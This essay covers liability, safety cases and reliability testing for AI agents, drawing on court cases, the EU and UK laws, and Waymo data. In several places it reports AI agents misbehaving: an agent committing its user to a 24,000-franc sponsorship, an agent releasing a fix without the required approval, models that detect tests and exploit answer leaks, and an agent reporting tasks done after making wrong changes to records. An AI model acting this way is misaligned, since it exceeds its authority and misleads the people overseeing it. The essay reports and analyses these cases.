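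Safety cases can also turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company had already decided to do. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. This fairly describes good practice, but the company that writes the case usually wants to sell the product, so much depends on whether somebody independent can reject the case.

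### What developers disclose

Deployers and users need to know which risks remain. Staufer and colleagues indexed 30 agents and looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each, such as guardrails, internal test results and outside testing. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had information in all eight categories, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in just one.

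The most autonomous products did little better. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents operated at the frontier of autonomy, and the developers of only four had disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies may run tests they do not publish, but a dental practice choosing between two purchasing agents can't rely on tests it doesn't know about. This is the latest edition of the index, but it describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025, and many will have changed since.

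The developer's work continues after release. A supplier may redesign its website, or the model developer may replace the model, and either change can invalidate earlier test results. The system provider needs to record failures such as duplicate orders, repeat its tests after each change, and be able to stop the agent quickly. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents had a documented way to be paused or stopped. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, ran autonomously with no documented stop control. Eighteen of the 30 had a channel for outsiders to report security flaws.

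### How a court judges a design

In a negligence case, skipping the hazard analysis, or finding the duplicate-order problem and ignoring it, would suggest that the developer had not taken reasonable care. US product liability law distinguishes manufacturing defects, for which liability is strict, from design defects and inadequate warnings. Herbosch (2025) notes in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that most AI errors come from training and therefore usually count as design defects. To prove a design defect, the victim generally has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer.

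The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, judges a design by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This is easy to show for the duplicate orders, where the alternative is an agent that checks the account first. It is much harder to show that different training data would have prevented a particular bad decision. Herbosch would treat poor training data like a manufacturing flaw, which would make the developer strictly liable for the harm it causes.

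Warnings have to be specific enough to act on. The manager would not learn from "AI can make mistakes" to look for duplicate orders after a website fails. A warning also generally doesn't excuse a developer who could reasonably have adopted a safer design. But users who understand a risk carry some of the responsibility for it. Herbosch gives the example of a doctor who relies on an AI tool while fully aware of its error rate.

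Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because even a careful developer's agent makes mistakes. Herbosch suggests borrowing a medical malpractice rule that lets patients recover damages for a lost chance of avoiding harm. If better testing would have had a 40% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss, the victim would receive $20,000.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Product liability law developed around physical goods such as cars and water heaters. The best-known attempt to apply it to a language model began after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024. In October that year his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters. She alleged that a chatbot imitating a character from *Game of Thrones* had encouraged him. She also sued the company's two founders and Google.

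The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

Courts generally do not treat ideas and expression as products, so the judge separated what the chatbot said from how the company had designed the app. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and presented its characters with human mannerisms. The judge treated the app as a product only to the extent that her claims arose from design defects like these. The judge drew on an earlier Florida case in which the plaintiff blamed a crash on the design of Lyft's app for drivers.

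The judge also held that, if Garcia's allegations were true, the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. She let Garcia pursue Google as a component manufacturer, based on the allegation that Google had supplied the underlying technology and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. Companies that supply models for other firms' agents could face similar claims.

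The parties agreed to settle before the case reached a jury. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reported the agreement from a court filing of 7 January 2026, but the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle similar suits from other families.

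So no court decided whether the app's design was defective, and other courts are free to disagree with the judge's reasoning. That reasoning may be easier to apply to agents than it was to a chatbot, because a duplicate order or a deleted database is hard to describe as the expression of an idea.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

No developer can take every precaution, so judges need a way to decide which ones were due. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, judges should compare B with the part of P × L that it would prevent.

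Suppose an agent has a 3% chance each year of causing a loss of $1,000,000. The developer can add one safeguard for $8,000 a year, and the deployer can then add another for $5,000.

| Situation | Yearly chance | Expected yearly loss | Cost of the added safeguard | Expected loss it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3% | $30,000 | – | – |
| Developer's safeguard | 1.5% | $15,000 | $8,000 | $15,000 |
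| Both safeguards | 0.5% | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Both precautions are required, because each costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Even when everyone takes reasonable care, an expected loss of $5,000 a year remains.

The result depends on what the deployer does. If the deployer's safeguard could reduce the risk to 0.5% by itself, and the developer's safeguard wouldn't reduce it further, the developer might argue that spending $8,000 on its own would be a waste. But a developer with hundreds of customers can't assume that all of them will take the precaution.

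The answer depends even more on the estimated 3% risk of loss. A safeguard that halves the risk of a $1,000,000 loss is worth its $8,000 cost only if the original risk was above 1.6%. At 1.2%, it would prevent just $6,000 of expected loss, and the developer could leave it out without being negligent. A year of records from a few dozen customers would be too little to reliably tell a 1.2% risk from a 3% risk. Past records may also be a poor guide to future risk, because developers update their models, deployers connect them to different tools, and attackers look for whatever the tests missed. The losses can be just as hard to value, since some, such as a patient's loss of privacy, have no market price.

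A company may have reason to do less than the test requires. Herbosch points out that a firm guided by profit will compare the cost of a safeguard with the liability claims it expects. If only one victim in four could prove a claim, the developer's $8,000 safeguard would save it $3,750 in damages instead of $15,000, so it would not pay for the safeguard.

### The "Reasonable Agent"

Courts could avoid some of these estimates by asking whether the developer had built in particular features. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four of them:

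1. Confirmation gates. The agent describes any high-risk action and waits for approval. An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
2. Stated uncertainty. When someone may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, it shows its sources and how sure it is.
3. Checks during the run. The system periodically verifies that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for, for example through a limit on tool calls or an outside evaluator.
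4. Tamper-evident logs. The developer or deployer keeps records of instructions, actions, permissions and approvals that nobody can alter unnoticed. If records are missing, the court may hold this against the company that controlled them.

A court can check for these features without understanding the model. Some products, such as Claude Code and Codex, already have part of what Yao wants, since they may ask before editing files or running commands. Yao argues that agents should also stop at legal and financial boundaries, such as before signing a contract or publishing a claim about someone.

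One of Yao's test cases is a real incident. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny start-up in San Francisco, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and went to bed. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* story, the agent found people connected with the event, sent them text messages and negotiated at length with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, which Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

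A confirmation gate would probably have prevented this. The agent would have had to wait until Heyneman woke up and might have lost the slot, but that would have been a much smaller loss than 24,000 francs. A check during the run might also have caught the conversation's shift from speaking to sponsorship. Stated uncertainty would have done little because Heyneman was asleep. The logs would not have prevented the incident, but they could settle whether the agent went against Heyneman's instructions, as the news story reports, or beyond them, as Yao says. The case against the developer is stronger if the agent broke an express ban on spending than if it filled a gap in a vague request.

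Yao compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor. Heyneman chose the goal, the agent chose the means, and a general request for access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure payment. If the product allowed such a deal without a spending cap or a confirmation step, the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts, he would share the fault. The comparison is imperfect because an agent, unlike a human contractor, cannot be sued. Still, the safer design was an ordinary one. Andrew Lee, whose company built the agent, told the newspaper that users might let a bot draft any number of emails but should not let it send any without checking first.

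A practical problem with Lee's advice is that people approve prompts without reading them. Doshi and colleagues warn that too many notifications lead to habituation and "security fatigue". If Heyneman's agent had asked before every text message, he might well have approved the sponsorship along with the rest. Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation gates and that the standard still needs testing in experiments and against court decisions.

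Users may approve actions without reading them, which is a good reason to use approval gates sparingly and rely on fixed limits where possible. A $500 spending cap, for example, works even if the user reads nothing. The same problem suggests that courts should not be satisfied just because a gate exists. If a developer can see from the logs that nearly everyone clicks "approve" within a second, the developer has little reason to count the gate as a safeguard. Even an attentive user may be the wrong person to ask if others bear the risk, as when the manager of a dental practice approves a cheaper anaesthetic for its patients.

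## How reliable must the system be, and how can that be shown?

Suppose the manager of the dental practice tells the purchasing agent to buy the cheapest anaesthetic, and it does so every time. The agent is reliable, but it endangers any patient who reacts badly to the cheaper product. Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), treats reliability and safety as separate properties. A reliable system does what its designers specified, and a safe one does not cause unacceptable losses. An unreliable system can also be safe. For example, an agent that crashes before placing half its orders may do little harm if the staff notice.

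Making a system more reliable can make it less safe. If the agent retries each order until it goes through, it will miss fewer orders but buy more things twice. So it helps to ask how reliably the system meets each safety constraint, such as keeping patients' data away from suppliers, rather than how reliable it is overall.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors are independent, its chance of finishing a 500-step task without an error is 0.999^500, or about 61%. To finish 99% of such tasks without an error, it would have to get each step right about 99.998% of the time.

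Real agents can do better or worse than this calculation predicts. They can sometimes notice and correct a mistake. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found that steps can become harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao gave two open models tasks in which every step had a checkable answer, then asked for twice as many steps. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the opening steps of the longer version, even though those steps were the same in both. The largest cause seemed to be the longer lists of data in the prompt. A developer who bases this calculation on error rates from short tasks may therefore overestimate reliability on long ones.

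The evaluator METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the lengths at which an agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On a typical version of the curve METR fits, an agent that succeeds at half of all 16-hour tasks would succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks and 99% of ten-minute tasks, but would reach 99.99% only on tasks lasting about six seconds. Nobody has checked the curve that far out, and most failed tasks hurt no one, but a long time horizon is not evidence that an agent almost never fails.

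How reliable a system must be also depends on how often it runs. If one run in 10,000 harms somebody, a product with a million runs a day will harm somebody about 100 times a day.

A developer needs many tests to show that failures are rarer than this. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 runs in total. An agent that fails once in 20,000 runs, half the permitted rate, still has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

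Testing alone cannot realistically show that a system is reliable enough to prevent the worst harms. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing that an aircraft meets this target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore also have to rely on design and backup systems, much as the purchasing agent's developer relies on the card issuer's spending limit.

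### How reliable agents were in 2026

Current tests measure much more common failures. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as web research. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times. The table shows their four dimensions of reliability and GPT-5.5's scores on the two benchmarks, out of 1, from Princeton's *Agent* page for the model.

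| Dimension | What the researchers measured | GPT-5.5's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, by similar steps and at similar cost | 0.61 and 0.84 |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded requests, new data formats and failing tools | 0.95 and 0.97 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | 0.80 and 0.84 |
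| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are | 1.00 and 0.96 |

GPT-5.5 completed 62.8% of the tasks on the first benchmark and 79.5% on the second. Across all 15 models, accuracy rose sharply over two years, but reliability improved only slightly. The agents mostly handled broken tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate but not consistently better at predicting which tasks they would fail. An agent that cannot predict its failures has trouble judging when to stop and ask a person.

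These scores need careful reading. An agent that succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs gets a score of (2p − 1)² for consistency in outcomes. Succeeding in four runs out of five therefore gives 0.36, while failing every time gives 1. The safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of its runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1%, though most people would much prefer the first. The researchers keep safety out of their overall score because averaging can hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, which is when an average is least informative.

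A perfect safety score is also limited evidence of safety. Running GAIA's 165 tasks five times makes 825 runs. If none had a violation, the 3/n rule would only rule out violation rates above 0.36%, which is 36 times the rate of 1 in 10,000.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each one 20 times. Software then checked whether the agent had changed the right records and nothing else. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, and completed all 20 runs successfully on 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of its runs but completed all 20 successfully on only 17.6% of the tasks.

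Opus 5's failures were concentrated in particular tasks. If it had had an equal and independent chance of success on every run, it would have been perfect on only about 0.03% of the tasks. A deployer can therefore find the tasks it cannot do and give them to people. Kimi-K3's failures were more scattered, so a successful trial is weaker evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Some failures are also hard to notice. In about one failed run in ten, on average, the agent made an incorrect change to a record, sometimes while reporting that the job was done. A customer may not find out for months that an agent has altered their claim by mistake.

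Even measurements of consistency can be unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that results varied between identical runs on 18% of tasks for a GPT model and up to 46% for Claude Sonnet. In an earlier round with the same configuration but more tasks, Sonnet's results had varied on only 25% of tasks. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in that round, but passed only 12 of them every time.

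### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, an unchanging system and tests that resemble real use. Agents often violate all three assumptions.

Failures tend to cluster. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Suppose a developer runs 500 tasks 60 times each and sees no failures in 30,000 runs. If the outcome depended entirely on the task, these would count as only 500 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.6% instead of 0.01%. Failures can also cluster after release. A flaw in a widely shared model that causes 100 harmful runs a day on average might cause none for months and then thousands in an afternoon.

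An update to the model can reset the count, because the 30,000 clean runs are evidence about the old version.

Test conditions may also differ from real ones. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a given time under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the websites, tools and requests an agent will meet, and that people don't agree on what counts as a failure. For example, an agent might reach the right result in an unsafe way. Performance in one setting can also be a poor guide to performance in another. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of the retail tasks but only 8% of the car insurance tasks.

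Finally, the model may recognise that it is in a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes such loopholes in its own setup. Some file paths revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and one folder it could open contained the answers. In many cases agents went straight to websites that hosted copies of the answers. The team closed these loopholes before publishing its final results. If an agent behaves better whenever it detects a test, running more tests will not help. The developer needs evidence from real use, which means exposing some people to the system before knowing how safe it is.

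### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide the best evidence of this kind, because crashes are fairly easy to define, companies know how far their cars have driven, and governments have counted human drivers' crashes for decades.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the American research institute RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

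Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is still too few to compare deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance. Injuries are much more common, so they allow firmer conclusions. The table compares Waymo's crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. (The counts in the first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.)

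| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with an injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with an injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with an injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another, with an injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |

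Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the Los Angeles record is stronger evidence of safety because it covers more miles. In Los Angeles it drove 67 million miles, so the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.045 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is therefore still very weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers.

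Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties on roads other than motorways, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. This comparison group includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the results might look less impressive if Waymo's cars were compared with new cars that have modern driver assistance. Waymo's reply is a study of 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. The age of the human-driven cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference, although the study does not separate out the most careful drivers.

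Some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*), and it does have gaps. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police count human drivers' crashes. If a cyclist swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a van, the injury would not appear in the comparison. If a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by several minutes, the delay would not appear in any crash statistics. The figures also combine years of software releases, so they do not directly measure the current version. Waymo relies on tests and a safety case to assess each version before release.

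Other possible errors would make Waymo's cars look less safe than they are. Waymo must report even minor contact, while people often do not report crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this in the figure for all injuries, but not in the figures for serious injuries or airbags. Missing crashes or the choice of drivers would have to change the result more than fivefold to cancel an 82% difference. Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but it publishes the data so that others can check the results. There is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people than the average driver in these cities, but that evidence does not cover snow, motorways or other companies' cars.

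### Safer than whom?

The average human driver is the easiest benchmark to measure, and beating it reduces injuries overall. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

Few drivers are exactly as safe as the average. Suppose human drivers average 4 injury crashes per million miles, and that drunk and distracted driving accounts for 10% of the miles and half of the crashes. Attentive, sober drivers then have about 2.2 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that has 3 per million miles is safer than the average driver but about a third more dangerous than an attentive, sober one. It therefore reduces the risk to pedestrians when it replaces a drunk driver but increases it when it replaces an attentive, sober one.

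The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter benchmark, a careful and competent human driver. This is close to the standard of reasonable care that negligence law already expects of people, so it gives pedestrians roughly what they could demand of a human driver. It is hard to measure because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. In simulations, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. This shows whether the software or the modelled driver would have avoided a particular crash, but the results depend on which situations are chosen and how well the simulation represents them.

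Requiring a system to match the best one available is a stricter standard still. If one company's cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, a rival whose cars have 3 is exposing people to a risk that engineers know how to avoid. This standard resembles the product liability test of whether a reasonable alternative design existed. But making it a condition for entering the market could protect the leading company from competition, because a newcomer cannot match a record of hundreds of millions of miles without first driving them. It makes more sense as a standard that companies must reach within a few years.

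All three benchmarks can hide harm to a particular group. The table gives invented injury figures per 100 million miles for a fleet whose software struggles to predict cyclists' behavior at dusk.

| Group | Human drivers | Self-driving fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 200 | 80 | −60% |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 12 | −60% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 28 | +40% |
| Total | 250 | 120 | −52% |

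The fleet prevents 130 injuries, but cyclists suffer eight more. The cyclists did not agree to this, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Similarly, airbags in the 1990s saved many more people than they killed, but some children died when an airbag hit them in crashes they would otherwise have survived. American regulators kept airbags and changed the rules, first to allow less forceful ones and later to require designs that reduce the danger to children and small adults.

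A rule against any new risk to any group would protect the cyclists by keeping the fleet off the road, but it would allow 130 more injuries per 100 million miles. Compliance would also be impossible to verify, because there are countless groups and small ones have too few crashes to measure. Waymo's figures show improvements for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but they do not show whether wheelchair users or children have benefited equally. A more workable rule would require companies to check the risk to each group they can measure, publish the results and fix what they reasonably can. A failure to predict cyclists at dusk would then need fixing however good the average was, as would software like Uber's in Tempe, which did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

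Choosing a benchmark for agents is harder because nobody keeps reliable counts of how often human office staff order the wrong anaesthetic or email a patient's file to a supplier. There is no equivalent of the crash rate to beat. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the tests begin and not combining them into one score. This at least stops a company from adjusting the standard to fit its product. Rabanser and colleagues would require more reliability as autonomy increases. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but it should not work alone.

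The minimum should also depend on who bears the loss. The dental practice might accept a duplicate order in one run out of 1,000, because the agent saves staff time and the goods can usually be returned. Its patients gain little from cheaper purchasing, and nobody can undo the leak of a medical record. They would be safer with an agent that cannot access patient files than with one that can and has passed 30,000 tests.

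## Where does the developer's responsibility end and the deployer's begin?

The provider of a dental practice's AI purchasing agent decides whether it works without access to patient files, and the practice decides what to connect it to. Both decisions affect whether the agent can open a patient's file, so if a file leaks, each company can blame the other's decision.

### Control, knowledge and closeness to the use

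IMDA's working group thought that responsibility should generally depend on how much control an actor has, what information it can get and how close it is to the end user. These criteria often point to different parties. The developer has the most control over the model's behaviour but rarely knows that a dental practice is using it. The practice knows its patients and suppliers but cannot retrain the model if it guesses when it should ask for clarification.

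The group, which included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, disagreed about what this means for model developers. Some members thought developers should test for general risks, such as made-up facts, bias, data leaks and manipulated prompts, and leave the risks of each particular use to deployers, because nobody can anticipate everything that thousands of customers will do with a model. Others thought developers should build in strong safeguards and tell everyone else more about the remaining risks, because they have the most control over their base models.

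Each view fits a different kind of risk. A model developer cannot know that one practice has a patient allergic to a certain anaesthetic. But if a model tends to work around obstacles when it should stop, that tendency will appear in thousands of products, and most deployers cannot train it out.

A weakness of the principle is that companies can choose how much control and knowledge they have. A system provider that offers no permission settings leaves the practice with nothing to set, and a practice that never opens the logs can truthfully say it knew of no problem. A fairer test is what each could reasonably have controlled and found out. Under that test, more than one company will often be responsible, because either could have prevented the same leak.

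### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and education, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that buys supplies for a dental practice would probably not qualify, but one that ranks the practice's job applicants would.

| Matter | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
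|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Reduces risks, tests the system and writes instructions for use | Follows the instructions and tells workers before using the system on them |
| Data | Checks the training and test data | Ensures that any input data it controls is relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns people with the competence, training and authority to do so |
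| Records | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Monitors the system after sale, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Monitors its use, suspends it if it presents a risk, and informs the provider and the authorities |

The deployer's column follows the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer can also end up with the provider's duties. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, lists the ways this happens:

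- The deployer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system. Roughly, this means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.
- It gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) uses invented examples to show that the line between developer and deployer is clear in some cases and blurred in others. A company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for ranking CVs becomes a provider, even though it has not altered the underlying system. The company's status is much less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and someone in personnel uses it to compare candidates. In another example, a retailer buys a high-risk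 system for screening job applicants. If it starts using the system to decide on promotions and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. If it only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied, it may change the risk without changing any code.

Agents fit these rules badly. Schnurr points out that an agent connected to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work without anyone having chosen that use, whereas the rule assumes that somebody deliberately changed the purpose. The paper also warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported the series in which it appeared, and such companies have an interest in where the threshold lies.)

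When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms could therefore leave the new provider with full duties and much less help. A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs.

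Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

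### One responsible company for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility to a company before anyone is hurt. A car needs official authorisation before it can legally drive itself, and each authorisation names an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for the way the car drives.

The Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, the state cannot prosecute that person for offences arising from how it drives, such as running a red light. The user-in-charge must stay fit to take over, and becomes responsible for the driving again once the car has signalled a handover and allowed enough time for it. People remain responsible throughout for duties such as insuring the car. The government has said it aims to implement the Act fully in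 the second half of 2027.

The Act would protect the owner of an authorised car who was reading a book when the system allowed it, but it would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in Tempe, because Uber's test vehicle depended on her to watch the road.

Interface's researchers propose a similar approach for agents, with five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two levels, where an agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, most of the liability stays with the user. Liability begins to shift to developers at levels three and four, and they bear the larger share at level five. This matches the control principle. However, a regulator approves a car for particular conditions, while many agents will attempt almost anything on any website. Users can also raise an agent's autonomy by switching off its approval prompts. If that alone moved liability to the developer, careless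 users would benefit. The level should depend on what the developer designed and advertised the product to do unsupervised.

### What the deployer has to do

The deployer chooses the agent's task, and IMDA's group thought that a deployer could fall below the standard of care by using an agent for the wrong job. For example, an agent that handles shop returns well may be unsuitable for insurance claims.

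The dental practice sets the card's spending limit and decides which records the agent can read, and it should withdraw access that the agent no longer needs. These restrictions also limit the damage from model errors that the practice could never have found.

IMDA's group suggested matching the level of human oversight to the risk. Routine orders go through and staff review only the exceptions, while a person authorises anything significant. That person needs enough time and the authority to refuse, and a receptionist who must clear 80 requests between patients lacks both.

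Monitoring matters most where several systems interact, because the deployer may be the only one who can see them all. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of an operation, and another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, using that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. The first vendor then releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. This shifts the scores, so the ward system may now miss patients who are deteriorating, even though nobody has changed it. Neither vendor has necessarily done anything wrong or can easily see the problem, but the hospital can detect it by comparing alarms and outcomes before and after each update.

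The deployer also needs a way to stop the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must halt "in a safe state", which can require more than pressing a stop button. If the practice stops its agent after the agent has cancelled one supplier but before it has confirmed another, the practice may run out of anaesthetic. Someone has to know which steps are unfinished, and how to block the card and revoke the agent's passwords.

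### Do human supervisors catch errors?

Experiments give reason to doubt an assumption behind many of these duties, that a person watching an AI system will notice its mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments to watch.

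Professionals also defer to incorrect AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 20% correctly, and even the most experienced rated only about 46% correctly.

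Neither experiment involved an agent, and agents add difficulties of their own. IMDA's paper describes an agent that had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to release the fix without approval. Users also stop approving each step as they grow used to an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, which suggests that they had moved from approving steps to watching for problems, though the figures don't show how many problems they missed.

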